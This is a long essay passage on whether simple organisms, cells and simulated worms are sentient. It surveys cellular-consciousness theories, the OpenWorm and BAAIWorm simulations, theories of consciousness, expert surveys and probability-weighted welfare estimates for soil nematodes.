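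*Cell consciousness* concludes that the equations leave no place for consciousness. That conclusion is too strong, for the same reason that a map of the nematode's circuit did not rule out feeling in the worm. But the equations undermine the claim that only feeling could explain what bacteria do. *Debunking a myth* objects that proponents of CBC assume a cell must be either a rigid robot or conscious, when ordinary chemistry already allows cells to adjust to circumstances.

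Reber refuses to infer a mind from clever behaviour in machines. He writes that poker programs can beat many people, but not because they know anything about poker. He therefore needs some other reason to infer a mind in bacteria. Our common ancestry with them doesn't settle the matter, because descendants often have abilities that their ancestors lacked. Reber and colleagues point out that flight and vision had precursors in ancient microbes, but those microbes could not fly, and the precursors of feeling may likewise have involved no feeling.

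Part of the dispute comes from the theory's vocabulary. Reber and colleagues treat "sentience", "consciousness" and "cognition" as loose synonyms, to avoid endless arguments over definitions. Any evidence of memory or decision-making in a cell therefore counts as evidence of sentience too. Their critics want them to show whether a cell can have these abilities without being sentient.

To support the theory that every living cell is sentient, Reber and colleagues ask why wounded plants would make their own anaesthetics if they felt no pain. According to *Cell consciousness*, plants store these compounds in sealed compartments or specialised cells and release them when an animal bites through, sedating or poisoning it. Neighbouring plant cells are shielded, so the compounds could hardly relieve those cells' pain.

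Reber and colleagues fairly complain that most scientists think consciousness requires a nervous system but have not explained what neurons do to create it that other cells cannot. Robinson and his co-authors cite brain injuries that abolish consciousness, and an experiment that reconstructed a Pink Floyd song from recordings of listeners' brain activity. This is good evidence that human experience depends on the brain but, as with the worm, it does not show that all experience does.

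### From having interests to feeling them

Thompson uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for feelings that are pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral, which is close to the narrow sense of the word. His argument does not require bacteria to be clever. He draws on the "enactive" approach in philosophy and biology, which explains minds and living things with the same concepts.

A cell constantly rebuilds itself. Its chemical reactions produce its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions together. If either fails, the cell falls apart. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. Later theorists added that a living thing must also regulate itself, by moving away from conditions that threaten to destroy it or by changing them. Sugar is good for a bacterium and a toxin is bad for it, whether or not anybody is there to judge, while nothing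 is good or bad for a stone because it has no such process to maintain.

In condensed form, the argument runs:

1. A system that must keep producing itself, and can regulate itself, responds to events as good or bad for it.
2. Every living cell is such a system.
3. Responding to events as good or bad for oneself requires being drawn or repelled by them, and so requires positive and negative feelings.
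4. Therefore every living cell has feelings.

Thompson accepts the first two steps but not the third, which moves from having interests to feeling them. The human body absorbs more iron from food when its stores are low. This is a response to something that is bad for the person, but the person does not feel the adjustment. The idea of responding to one's own good therefore doesn't contain the idea of feeling it. (Thompson would warn against concluding that bacteria feel nothing, because a process that goes on unfelt inside a conscious person may be a poor guide to how a whole bacterium lives.)

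The third step might still be true if feeling were the best explanation of how bacteria behave. But Thompson sees no compelling reason to infer feeling from their behavior as long as we can explain their swimming without it. He also notes that the immune system and insect colonies arguably sustain and regulate themselves in the required way, but we don't think of either as a sentient individual.

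Thompson also considers an argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that only a living being can recognise life. On this view, we could not identify a bacterium as an individual with purposes from physics and chemistry alone. We can do so because we know from our own case what it is to be alive, which for us includes feeling. Thompson thinks this could justify attributing feeling to all life, though not as a scientific argument. The inference is doubtful even outside science, because a capacity we need in order to recognise something may be absent from the thing itself, as when we use eyesight to recognise a painting.

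Thompson ends undecided, because he finds the case for limiting sentience to animals inconclusive too. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, for instance, rejects sentience in bacteria partly because feeling doesn't seem to him to be involved in what they do. Thompson had the opposite impression when the biologist Lynn Margulis showed him her films of microbes. Both impressions are weak evidence, since people also readily believe that a robot vacuum cleaner wants its charger.

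Ginsburg and Jablonka complain that sentience in cells is assumed as an axiom rather than argued for. Thompson replies that scientists may adopt an axiom and judge it by the models and experiments it leads to. That is reasonable, but the axiom then has to contribute something to those models and experiments. Researchers studied how *Stentor* habituates to taps by measuring contractions and proteins, and none of their results depended on whether the cell felt the taps.

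### Trillions of cells and one person

A human body contains roughly 30 trillion human cells. If each is sentient, the body seems to contain 30 trillion subjects as well as the person. The number could be higher, since Baluška and colleagues also expect some consciousness in tissues, organs and mitochondria, which descend from bacteria and supply our cells with energy.

According to Thompson, Reber and Baluška respond that each cell keeps its own sentience, and that the organism's experience comes from integrating the sentience of all its cells. Reber models this on implicit learning, in which people pick up patterns without being aware of it. Thompson compares the proposal with Leibniz's account of the sea, in which we hear the roar of all the waves together but cannot make out the sound of any one.

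The comparison leaves out what most needs explaining, which is how the cells' experiences are supposed to produce a listener. On the beach, a listener is already there to hear all the waves. Baluška and colleagues add that we could not act as unitary organisms if we were aware of what our cells experience. That may explain why it is useful for us not to notice those experiences, but it does not explain how they combine into ours.

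Reber and colleagues also argue that to cooperate in their trillions, cells must each know that they know things and that other cells know things too. *Cell consciousness* objects that experiments have found evidence of such an understanding of other minds only in humans, apes, monkeys, dolphins and crows. Bricks in an arch support each other without knowing anything, and cells that respond to each other's chemical signals could likewise cooperate without knowing that other cells have minds.

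Dreamless sleep is also hard to explain if a person's consciousness is simply the sum of their cells' consciousness. The person loses consciousness, yet their neurons are still alive, with excitable membranes and working microtubules, and still signal to each other. The same is largely true of a patient under general anaesthetic.

A defender of CBC can answer that the person loses consciousness but the cells do not. This is consistent, and it also answers the objection that the nervous system does many things unconsciously, such as reflexes, because each neuron might feel something that never becomes part of what the person feels. But it means that conscious cells are not enough to make a person conscious, so the difference must lie in how they interact. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* reports that the brain processes a stimulus across a wider and more varied network when the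 person is conscious of it. This finding first came from studies of anaesthesia, perception and unresponsive patients. Theories of the brain already try to explain why such networks matter, and adding that each neuron has its own experiences does not yet help them do so.

*A litmus test for plant consciousness* notes that researchers have anaesthetised single cells as well as whole plants. If a cell that stops responding has lost awareness, as proponents of the cellular basis of consciousness (CBC) theory suggest, then some of a surgical patient's cells may lose awareness along with the patient. This would not explain why people are unconscious during ordinary sleep, when their cells have received no drug.

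### Whether the theory avoids the problem of emergence

Reber's main objection to rival theories is what he calls the emergentist's dilemma. If birds, say, were the first sentient animals, then the first sentient birds had parents that felt nothing, and some change in the brain must suddenly have produced experience. He thinks every theory on which brains create minds needs a miracle to explain that change. CBC avoids the problem because it holds that all living things have always been sentient.

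On Reber's view, the molecules that formed the first cell had no experience, but the cell did. He concedes that this requires a miracle too, but "a very small one". By 2023 he and his colleagues were acknowledging that they faced their own emergentist's dilemma, which they hoped research on the origin of life would help to resolve.

Several commentators doubted that Reber had made progress. Safina (2016), in *Reber’s caterpillar offers no help*, thought he had shifted the question of where the mind is without addressing it. Ball (2016), in *No help on the hard problem*, argued that even if amoebae are conscious, the theory doesn't explain why they feel the way they do. Broude (2016), in *Still wondering how flesh can feel*, objected that Reber asserts that minds are continuous across species but doesn't defend the claim.

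Reber compares consciousness with gravity. Physicists don't ask what extra ingredient makes mass gravitate, and he thinks we should likewise accept that certain kinds of living matter have experience. But all mass gravitates, however it is arranged. In Reber's theory, carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms produce experience only when they form a living cell, so he still has to explain what the arrangement adds.

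Tracing the origin of feeling to the first cell may make the problem easier to study. A cell has fewer parts than a brain, and Ball allows that studying simple minds might help us find a theory of consciousness. It is less clear whether the origin of feeling becomes easier to explain. The first cell's feelings would presumably have been faint, but we would still need to explain how any feeling arose where there had been none.

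### Viruses, stones and machines

Panpsychism attributes experience to matter in general, so unlike biopsychism, it does not limit experience to living things.

| | Biopsychism, as in CBC | Panpsychism |
|---|---|---|
| Virus outside a cell | Not sentient, because it isn't alive | Its matter has experience; the whole virus may have none |
| Stone | Not sentient | Its matter has experience; the stone usually does not count as a subject |
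| Computer | Not sentient | Its matter has experience; panpsychists can disagree about the whole machine |

The claim that all and only living systems are sentient depends on what "living" means, as Thompson points out in *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience*. A virus does not produce its own parts, so it is not alive if life requires self-production. But it has genes and evolves, so someone who defines life by these traits might have to call it sentient.

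The claim that all living things are sentient is also separate from the claim that only living things are. Thompson's argument about self-maintenance concerns whether being alive is enough for sentience, and he leaves open whether a robot could be sentient without being alive. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defends the view that only living systems are conscious, but perhaps not all of them. Someone could therefore deny that bacteria are sentient and also deny that a computer could ever feel anything.

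Biopsychism can also be compatible with panpsychism. Thompson suggests that all matter might have some elementary experience, but that only organisms are sentient individuals, because only they separate themselves from their surroundings. Panpsychists would then have a reason to treat a bacterium as a subject and a stone as a mere collection of matter.

A virus that enters a cell replicates using the cell's machinery. On CBC, the cell was already sentient, and the virus still seems to lack the sensory apparatus and memory that the theory requires, so the infection should not create a second subject. For a panpsychist, the virus's matter has experience both before and after it enters the cell.

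## Simulated worms and minimal artificial agents

Nobody has yet written a computer program that behaves exactly like a nematode. Such a program would feel nothing if only living things can be sentient, but if sentience depends on how the worm's neurons affect one another, the case for the program's sentience might be as strong as the case for the worm's.

### Attempts to build a worm in software

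On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole *C. elegans* brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, noticed the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had gathered a team for what became OpenWorm, according to Asterisk's *we can must and will simulate nematode brains*.

*OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the two main programs used to simulate the worm. c302 simulates neurons and muscles, and Sibernetic simulates the body as a mass of particles in a fluid or gel. The researchers set the neurons' activity by hand, c302 calculated the calcium level in each muscle, and Sibernetic converted those levels into forces that bent the body. The body sent no signals back to the neurons, so the simulated worm could not react to anything it touched. Direct electrical recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion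 channels, so the team had to estimate the properties of the rest from similar channels in other species.

BAAIWorm, which a team led by Lei Ma at Peking University published in December 2024, simulates the feedback loop between a worm's neurons, body and environment. The concentration of simulated food affects the neurons, the neurons drive the muscles, and the muscles move the body to a place where the concentration is different.

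| | OpenWorm, 2018 | BAAIWorm, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Simple or detailed models, with activity set by hand | 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel |
| Body | Particles | 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles |
| Senses | None connected | Food concentration |
| Behaviour | Basic crawling | Zigzag crawling towards food |

Accounts of BAAIWorm disagree about its size. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes it as a model of the entire 302-neuron system. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give a figure of 136 neurons and list the complete network as work still to be done. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, describe it as a model of one sensorimotor circuit.

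The wiring map doesn't show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Ma's team adjusted these properties until the correlations between the model's neurons resembled those in recordings from real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the model's correlations were typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team did not strictly require each synapse to match the transmitter it is known to use, so some connections in the model may excite neurons that they inhibit in the worm.

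Real worms also zigzag towards attractive things, as *The embodied brain* (2026) notes, but a model with this much freedom can produce the right movement through a different mechanism from the worm's. In one experiment, for example, a simulated fly walked realistically after researchers gave it the worm's wiring diagram for a brain and trained it by trial and error to copy the steps of real flies.

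Simulations also leave out much of the worm's chemistry. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes any of them. They also describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues switched on neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also communicate outside synapses.

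BAAIWorm senses only food, so it cannot yet be given the choice that real worms faced at the ring of fructose. It has no way to detect harm, so it would not meet even the first of the LSE's markers.

OpenWorm is still active in 2026. Its roadmap describes the core simulation as functional, with 83 stabilisation issues outstanding, and plans a complete adult of 959 cells by the end of "Phase 6". In May John White, who led the original mapping of the worm's neurons, gave the project his share of the Wiley Prize, the largest single gift it has received (*John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*, 2026). Others are moving worm models onto new hardware. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) concerns Loihi-2, a chip designed to work somewhat like neurons. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026)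 suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years.

### What would follow from a faithful copy

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation need only match the original's behavior, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of that behavior at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was gone.

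In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch uses OpenWorm to warn against complacency about artificial sentience. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that we can't responsibly ignore. Birch thinks that if a later project emulated a candidate's brain, and the emulation showed the same markers of sentience as the animal, we should treat the emulation as a candidate too.

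He considers what chatbots say poor evidence of feeling, because they have learned from human writing to produce the words people take as signs of it. An emulated bee that chose a hot feeder for its richer sugar would, by contrast, do so because it had a copy of a real bee's mechanism for choosing.

This reply deals with imitation, but it also means that the emulation's behaviour adds almost nothing to the case for its sentience. A good enough copy of a bee's brain will show the bee's markers whether or not it feels anything. The case therefore rests on the evidence from real bees and the premise that the programmers copied whatever makes a bee sentient. Someone who thinks bees are probably sentient can consistently reject that premise. Birch needs it only to be plausible enough to justify precautions.

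### A circuit that habituates and a transistor that learns

It takes far less than an emulated animal to meet the simpler markers. In *Engineering Basal Cognition*, Jordi Pla-Mauri and Ricard Solé design a bacterium that would glow in response to a chemical signal and glow less each time the signal came. It would work like this:

1. The signal molecule enters the cell and binds to a receptor protein.
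2. The bound receptor switches on two genes. One makes a fluorescent protein, which is the response. The other makes a protein called LacI.
3. LacI partly blocks the gene for the fluorescent protein.
4. The cell quickly destroys the fluorescent protein, so the glow fades between signals. LacI lasts much longer and builds up.

Let *I* be the amount of LacI when a signal arrives. In the model, LacI reduces production of the fluorescent protein to 1 ÷ (1 + *I*²) of its full rate. With the decay rate and signal spacing in the paper's example, about a tenth of the LacI disappears between signals. If each signal adds 0.7 units (an invented figure), the response falls as follows.

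| Signal | LacI when it arrives | Rate of production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 72% |
| 3 | 1.20 | 41% |
| 4 | 1.71 | 26% |

After a long enough rest, the LacI decays and the full response returns. Slightly rewiring the same parts produces sensitisation. In this version, LacI blocks a second repressor that would otherwise suppress receptor production, so each signal leaves the cell with more receptors for the next. Pla-Mauri and Solé only simulated these circuits, but they chose well-understood genetic parts so that others could build them.

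Engineers have also made devices that can be conditioned. Xiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Devices and Applications*, include Pavlovian conditioning among the uses of a transistor made from conducting plastic. A voltage pushes ions from a liquid or gel into the plastic, which changes how well it carries current. If some ions stay there, the device's next response depends on earlier voltages. An engineer could condition such a device by pairing a "bell" signal too weak to produce an output with a "food" signal strong enough to produce one. The pairing would leave the plastic more conductive, so the bell signal alone would then produce an output.

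Few people would attribute feelings to either device, or to the gel that came to melt under light alone. An organism might learn in a richer way than these devices do, but the experimenter has to show that it does.

### The small network argument

Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner used the same tactic against theories of consciousness in *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007). They argued that a network of fewer than ten neurons can meet most of these theories' criteria for consciousness.

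Some theories hold that a perception becomes conscious when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Two neurons that excite each other already have that kind of feedback. The broadcasting described by global workspace theory takes a few more units. In a seven-unit system, three units could each respond to a different stimulus and inhibit the other two, so that only one stays active. If all three also connect to the remaining four, one each for memory, planning, speech and movement, the active unit's signal reaches the whole system.

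A defender of the theory must either accept that the network is conscious or add a condition that excludes it. Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and Herzog made this one of their tests in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (2021). They want defenders of each theory to explain which small systems are conscious under it and why.

A theory could exclude the small network by requiring more units, but its proponents would then have to explain why the number matters. Feinberg and Mallatt's tentative minimum of 100,000 neurons doesn't explain this, because they based it on animals they had already counted as conscious. A richer condition, such as unlimited associative learning, at least describes something the small network can't do, but it still needs support beyond the fact that it excludes the cases we want to exclude.

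Another reply is to limit the theory's scope. Perhaps broadcasting makes the difference between conscious and unconscious perception in a human brain, but only because that brain already has whatever else consciousness requires. This is a good defence of the theory as an account of people, but it also means that we learn little from finding feedback or broadcasting in a nematode until somebody identifies those other requirements.

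Under integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, even very small networks can be conscious. The theory measures consciousness by Φ (phi), roughly how much the causal powers of a whole system exceed those of its parts taken separately. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi describe a "minimally conscious photodiode" with two elements that affect each other. A network in which signals travel only forwards has a Φ of zero, however intelligent its behaviour.

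The theory attributes much less consciousness to conventional computers, because it considers their physical circuits and not the programs they run. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay and colleagues describe a simple computer that reproduces the behaviour of a four-unit network but not its causal structure. On this theory, a computer running a perfect emulation of a person's brain would not have that person's experiences, although some of its small components might have a trace of experience. BAAIWorm on an ordinary computer would then have a weaker case for consciousness than the photodiode. A chip built like a nervous system could have a stronger case, but the label "brain-like" is not enough to qualify Loihi-2, because each of its cores updates many simulated neurons in turn.

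Doerig, Herzog and others object that a larger network without feedback could do anything that a network with feedback does over a limited time. The theory would call only the network with feedback conscious, though no behavioural test could tell the two apart. Its supporters answer that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than on its behaviour. That is consistent, but it means that only the theory's success in other cases can support its conclusion about the photodiode.

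### Thermostats, reward learners and a game character

David Chalmers suggested in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that even a thermostat, which most people use as an example of something that feels nothing, might have experiences. He imagined moving down from people through fish and slugs to very simple networks, and could not see where experience would have to disappear, though one could equally move up from the thermostat without finding a point where it had to begin. A thermostat has three states that affect what it does: too cold, too hot and about right. If experience goes with information wherever it occurs, as Chalmers speculated, each state might come with an experience far simpler than anything we can imagine, with no thought or sense of self. He did not claim to have established this.

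Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, considers programs that learn from reward in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014). Such a program keeps a score for each action, raises or lowers it according to the result, and favours the action with the highest score. Tomasik describes similarities to how reward works in animal brains. He concludes that programs of the time had a very small but nonzero moral importance, because sentience may come in degrees. He argues that even someone who thinks sentience is all or nothing should give these programs some chance of being sentient.

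The parallel is harder to draw for pain. A program that chooses between two levers with rewards of −10 and −5 will learn to pull the second. If the programmer adds 100 to both rewards and to the starting scores, the program will learn the same choice from rewards of 90 and 95. Either it has gone from suffering to pleasure with no change in what it does, or the negative rewards never indicated suffering. Tomasik could say that the bad feeling comes from doing worse than expected, which the shift leaves unchanged, but this is a further claim about which part of the program matters.

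In his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser tested his intuitions about consciousness on the hero of a simple puzzle game, *MESH: Hero*. A player could describe the hero as seeing obstacles, avoiding dangers and pursuing a goal. Muehlhauser, who had access to the code, did not think the basic character was conscious or mattered morally. The example is useful because the hero has no hidden biology to appeal to. Anyone who accepts goal-seeking or avoidance as enough for sentience in a worm has to explain what the worm has that the hero lacks.

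### Whether consciousness needs biology

The simplest reason to treat a worm differently from its simulation is that the worm is alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on properties of living systems. The same program can run on many machines, but Seth doubts that what a brain does can be separated from what it is made of in the same way. A neuron has to keep itself alive, and its signals depend on its metabolism. He also thinks that experience depends on how brains predict and regulate the state of the body. Simulating these processes might not produce feeling, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet.

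The storm comparison assumes that feeling is more like rain than like arithmetic, which is the point in dispute. A simulated calculator really does add. Seth claims only that life is necessary for feeling, which is consistent with much of the body's regulation going unfelt, as in Thompson's example of iron.

The philosopher Ned Block doesn't treat life itself as a requirement for consciousness. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he asks whether consciousness depends on the computations a brain performs or on the biological mechanisms that carry them out, such as the mixture of electrical and chemical signalling in nervous systems. He doesn't claim to know, but he argues that sophisticated AI has a stronger claim to consciousness than many simple animals if computation is what matters, and a weaker one if the mechanism is.

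The nematode has neurons and synapses but performs fairly modest computations, so the case for its sentience is stronger if Block's biological alternative is right. For plants and *Stentor*, which use electrical and chemical signals without neurons, the answer would depend on which part of the mechanism matters. BAAIWorm is a weak candidate on both biological and computational criteria, since it has no living cells and computes less than the worm.

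## Expert surveys, probability estimates and decisions under doubt

In 2020, about a quarter of philosophers thought that some worms are conscious, and very few thought the same of AI systems at the time. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including "for which groups are some members conscious?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). The table gives the rounded shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer, as reported by the SelfAwarePatterns blog in *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021).

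| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95% |
| Cats | 89% |
| Newborn babies | 84% |
| Fish | 65% |
| Future AI systems | 39% |
| Flies | 35% |
| Worms | 24% |
| Plants | 7% |
| Current AI systems (in 2020) | 3% |
| Particles | 2% |

Someone who thinks that earthworms are conscious and nematodes are not should still have chosen "worms", so 24 per cent is probably too high for *C. elegans*. The list has no entry for jellyfish or single cells. The shares also don't measure confidence. The same result could occur if a quarter of philosophers were sure that worms are conscious, or if most were undecided and a quarter leaned towards yes.

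Small differences near the bottom of the table mean little, given that 5 per cent of respondents did not choose adult humans. Only 2 per cent chose particles, yet *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021) notes that far more favoured panpsychism in another question. Some panpsychists attribute experience to the universe as a whole, not to its particles, which may explain part of the gap.

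The 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness collected signatures, so it shows what its signatories could agree on but not how many researchers disagree. Besides vertebrates, it lists "at minimum, cephalopod mollusks, decapod crustaceans and insects", as Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) reports. It does not list nematodes, jellyfish, sea anemones, spiders or snails, but the phrase "at minimum" does not rule them out. Andrews explains in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that the conclusion is that insect consciousness deserves research and that people should take precautions in the meantime, not that insects are obviously conscious. She wants scientists to assume that every animal is conscious, so one can support the declaration without thinking that the animals it omits feel nothing.

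### Four researchers and their estimates

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose work includes animal welfare, spent 2018 and 2019 reviewing the evidence on invertebrates. It checked 18 groups of organisms for 53 features that might indicate felt pleasure or pain. Plants, protists (single cells with a nucleus, such as *Paramecium*) and prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells) served as comparisons, to show how often such features occur in organisms that most people think feel nothing.

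Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues explain that the team's four members were evenly split on whether publishing probabilities was a good idea, so they compromised on an unofficial piece in which each gave a personal view. Daniela Waldhorn ranked the groups in words, Marcus Davis and Peter Hurford gave numbers, and Jason Schukraft argued against giving any.

| Organism | Waldhorn | Davis (range) | Hurford |
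|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | Probably yes | 5% to 50% | 30% |
| *C. elegans* | Probably no | About 0 to under 1% | Under 2% |
| Moon jellyfish | Probably no | About 0 to under 1% | Under 3% |
| Plants | Very probably no | About 0 to 0.000001% | Under 1% |
| Protists | Very probably no | About 0 to 0.0000001% | Under 1% |

Davis put the probability that a plant is sentient at no more than one in a hundred million, but he didn't claim he could distinguish that from one in a million. He thought estimating this probability would require estimating the chance that more or less everything he understood about sentience was wrong, and he knew of nothing to base that on. For practical purposes he treated the probability as zero.

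The review changed some of their minds, though not always in favour of sentience. Davis was surprised to find conditioned learning almost everywhere, including in single cells and in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. He decided that such learning wasn't very impressive and largely disregarded it. Hurford, working from memory, thought his estimate for fruit flies had risen from 10 to 30 per cent, while his estimates for worms, jellyfish, plants and microbes had fallen. Both wrote before the experiments in which box jellyfish and sea anemones learned by association, although Davis would presumably have discounted those too.

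Schukraft agreed that there was basically no reason to think plants or microbes are sentient, but he objected to putting numerical probabilities on sentience. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, but nobody can check a probability of sentience this way. He also expected readers to copy the figures into spreadsheets without the caveats.

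### How the figure of 6.8 per cent came about

Rethink Priorities later calculated a probability of 6.8 per cent for *C. elegans*, several times higher than either Davis or Hurford had given. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, sets out the method, which in outline is this:

1. Start with the opinions of Waldhorn, Davis and Hurford (now Peter Wildeford), giving each a third of the weight. Waldhorn's "probably no" has to be turned into numbers first.
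2. Take each feature that the team is confident matters for sentience, and turn a reviewer's judgement about the worm into a probability. "Likely no" becomes something between 0 and 25 per cent, for example, and "lean yes" something between 50 and 75. "Unknown" counts as absent.
3. Draw at random whether the worm has each feature, and add up the ones it has.
4. Do the same for mental processes that sometimes run unconsciously in people.
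5. Adjust the starting probability by comparing the two scores, and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times.

The adjustment amounts to

new probability = starting probability × (worm's score ÷ unconscious human score)^¼

If the worm shows no more of these features than unconscious human processes do, the probability that it is sentient doesn't rise. This is a sensible attempt to account for the possibility that an organism without feelings might pass the same tests. The exponent of ¼ makes the adjustment smaller, and Duffy calls the choice of exponent somewhat arbitrary.

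The worm's average starting probability was 7.8 per cent. The drop to 6.8 per cent implies that its score was roughly 58 per cent of the score for an unconscious human. Without the exponent, the same scores would have given about 4.5 per cent. The final figure therefore came mostly from the starting opinions, and the data on behaviour and anatomy changed it only modestly.

Those opinions were far apart. The model used 10 to 35 per cent for Waldhorn's "probably no", while the other two had said under 1 and under 2 per cent. The average is high because of that range, and the median simulation result is only 0.4 per cent. The model's author has since called the range an off-the-cuff judgement and would now prefer a figure lower than 6.8 per cent.

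The evidence also gets counted twice, because the three researchers had formed their opinions after reviewing much the same features. The 6.8 per cent figure averages the views of three people who disagreed, one of whom did not want to give a number, so it would be a mistake to read it as a measurement.

### The same facts, two probabilities

Careful readers of the same evidence can still disagree. For example, two people, Anna and Ben, might accept everything in the literature about *C. elegans*, including its 302 neurons, its behaviour at the ring of fructose, its short memories and its failure at trace conditioning. They might also agree on how likely the worm is to be sentient if a given kind of theory is true, and differ only in how likely they think each kind of theory is to be true. All the numbers in the table are invented.

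| What sentience requires | Chance that the worm is sentient, if so | Anna's weight | Ben's weight | Adds for Anna | Adds for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brain with detailed maps of the body and the world | 0% | 97.5% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| A simple nervous system that combines signals and assigns them value | 75% | 2% | 48% | 1.5% | 36% |
| Being alive | 100% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.5% | 4% |
| **Total** | | | | **2%** | **40%** |

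Suppose new experiments show that the worm can learn across a gap in time after all, and Anna and Ben both raise the figure in the second row from 75 to 90 per cent. Ben's total rises from 40 to about 47 per cent, but Anna's rises only from 2 to 2.3. Hers stays low because the theory she finds most credible requires something else for sentience, which the worm still lacks even if it can learn across a gap.

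A marker would have to be about 33 times as likely in a sentient worm as in an unfeeling one to raise Anna's estimate to Ben's 40 per cent. Nobody can measure that ratio, because it would take one group of worms known to be sentient and another known not to be. Experimenters can do something close to this in people by comparing the brain's response to a picture that a volunteer reports seeing with its response to one that the volunteer doesn't. A worm can't report, and nobody has a validated way of making a worm, an anemone, a pea or a *Stentor* process something unconsciously that it would otherwise process consciously.

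Studies of people might still change how much weight Anna and Ben give each theory, but they disagree mainly about what a creature without a human brain would need in order to be conscious. On that question they rely on their starting probabilities, and there is no agreed method for choosing those. Schwitzgebel thinks we have little basis for confident claims about how widespread consciousness is, as he writes in *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?*, and a snail has far more neurons than a nematode.

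Comparisons between organisms are more reliable than absolute probabilities. Anna and Ben can agree that a bee is more likely to be sentient than a nematode, and a nematode more likely than a pea, because the theories they take seriously either rank the three in that order or treat them as equal. Waldhorn and Davis both trusted their rankings more than any absolute number. However, a ranking does little to help someone decide how much to spend on nematodes.

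### Multiplying by the number of nematodes

Soil scientists estimate that the world's topsoil contains about 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes, or some 55 billion for every person alive. Suppose that each has a 1 per cent chance of being sentient and that, if it is, its welfare counts for a millionth of a person's. Then

4.4 × 10²⁰ × 0.01 × 0.000001 = 4.4 × 10¹²

In expectation, soil nematodes would matter as much as 4.4 trillion people, about 550 times the human population. Anna's 2 per cent would double the total, and Ben's 40 per cent would multiply it by 40.

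The expected value is about the same whether one nematode in a hundred is sentient or there is a 1 per cent chance that nearly all of them are. The probability here is of the second kind, because nematodes are fairly alike and the realistic possibilities are that nearly all of them are sentient or that none is. Someone who acts on the calculation therefore accepts a 99 per cent chance of helping nobody in return for a 1 per cent chance of helping a vast number of animals.

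The welfare weight is even harder to estimate than the probability. Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of charities, has experimented with a formula that divides the animal's number of neurons by the human number, about 86 billion, and raises the result to a power. He has tried exponents from 0 to 2 and speculatively favours ½. For a worm with 302 neurons and a 1 per cent chance of sentience, the formula gives these results.

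| Exponent | Weight of one worm's welfare (a person's = 1) | All soil nematodes, in equivalent people |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.00006 | 260 trillion |
| 1 | 0.0000000035 | 15 billion |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 54 |

The world's nematodes might therefore matter more than thirty thousand times as much as humanity, or about as much as the passengers on a bus. Using Ben's probability instead of Anna's changes the total by a factor of 20, while changing the exponent from 2 to ½ changes it by a factor of nearly five trillion. Experiments on worms provide no evidence about which exponent is right. In *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, an exchange from April 2026, Jim Buhler argues that unless we have a good argument about the size of a simple animal's welfare, we don't know whether it matters enough to affect our decisions. Another participant replies that without a theory connecting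 neurons to welfare, it is unreasonable to be confident that simpler brains have much less of it. Both points seem right, so we still don't know which exponent to use.

### What Grilo concludes, and the objections

Farming changes how many nematodes live in a field. In 2025 Grilo calculated how various charities and purchases affect soil nematodes, mites and springtails (tiny jumping relatives of insects), and concluded that these effects are usually far larger than the intended ones. For example, he estimated that the charities rated most highly by the evaluator GiveWell would benefit soil animals 87,600 times as much as they benefit people. People whose lives are saved go on eating, which requires cropland, and Grilo thinks that cropland supports fewer soil animals. His best guess is that these animals' lives contain more suffering than pleasure, so he counts a decrease in their numbers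 as an improvement.

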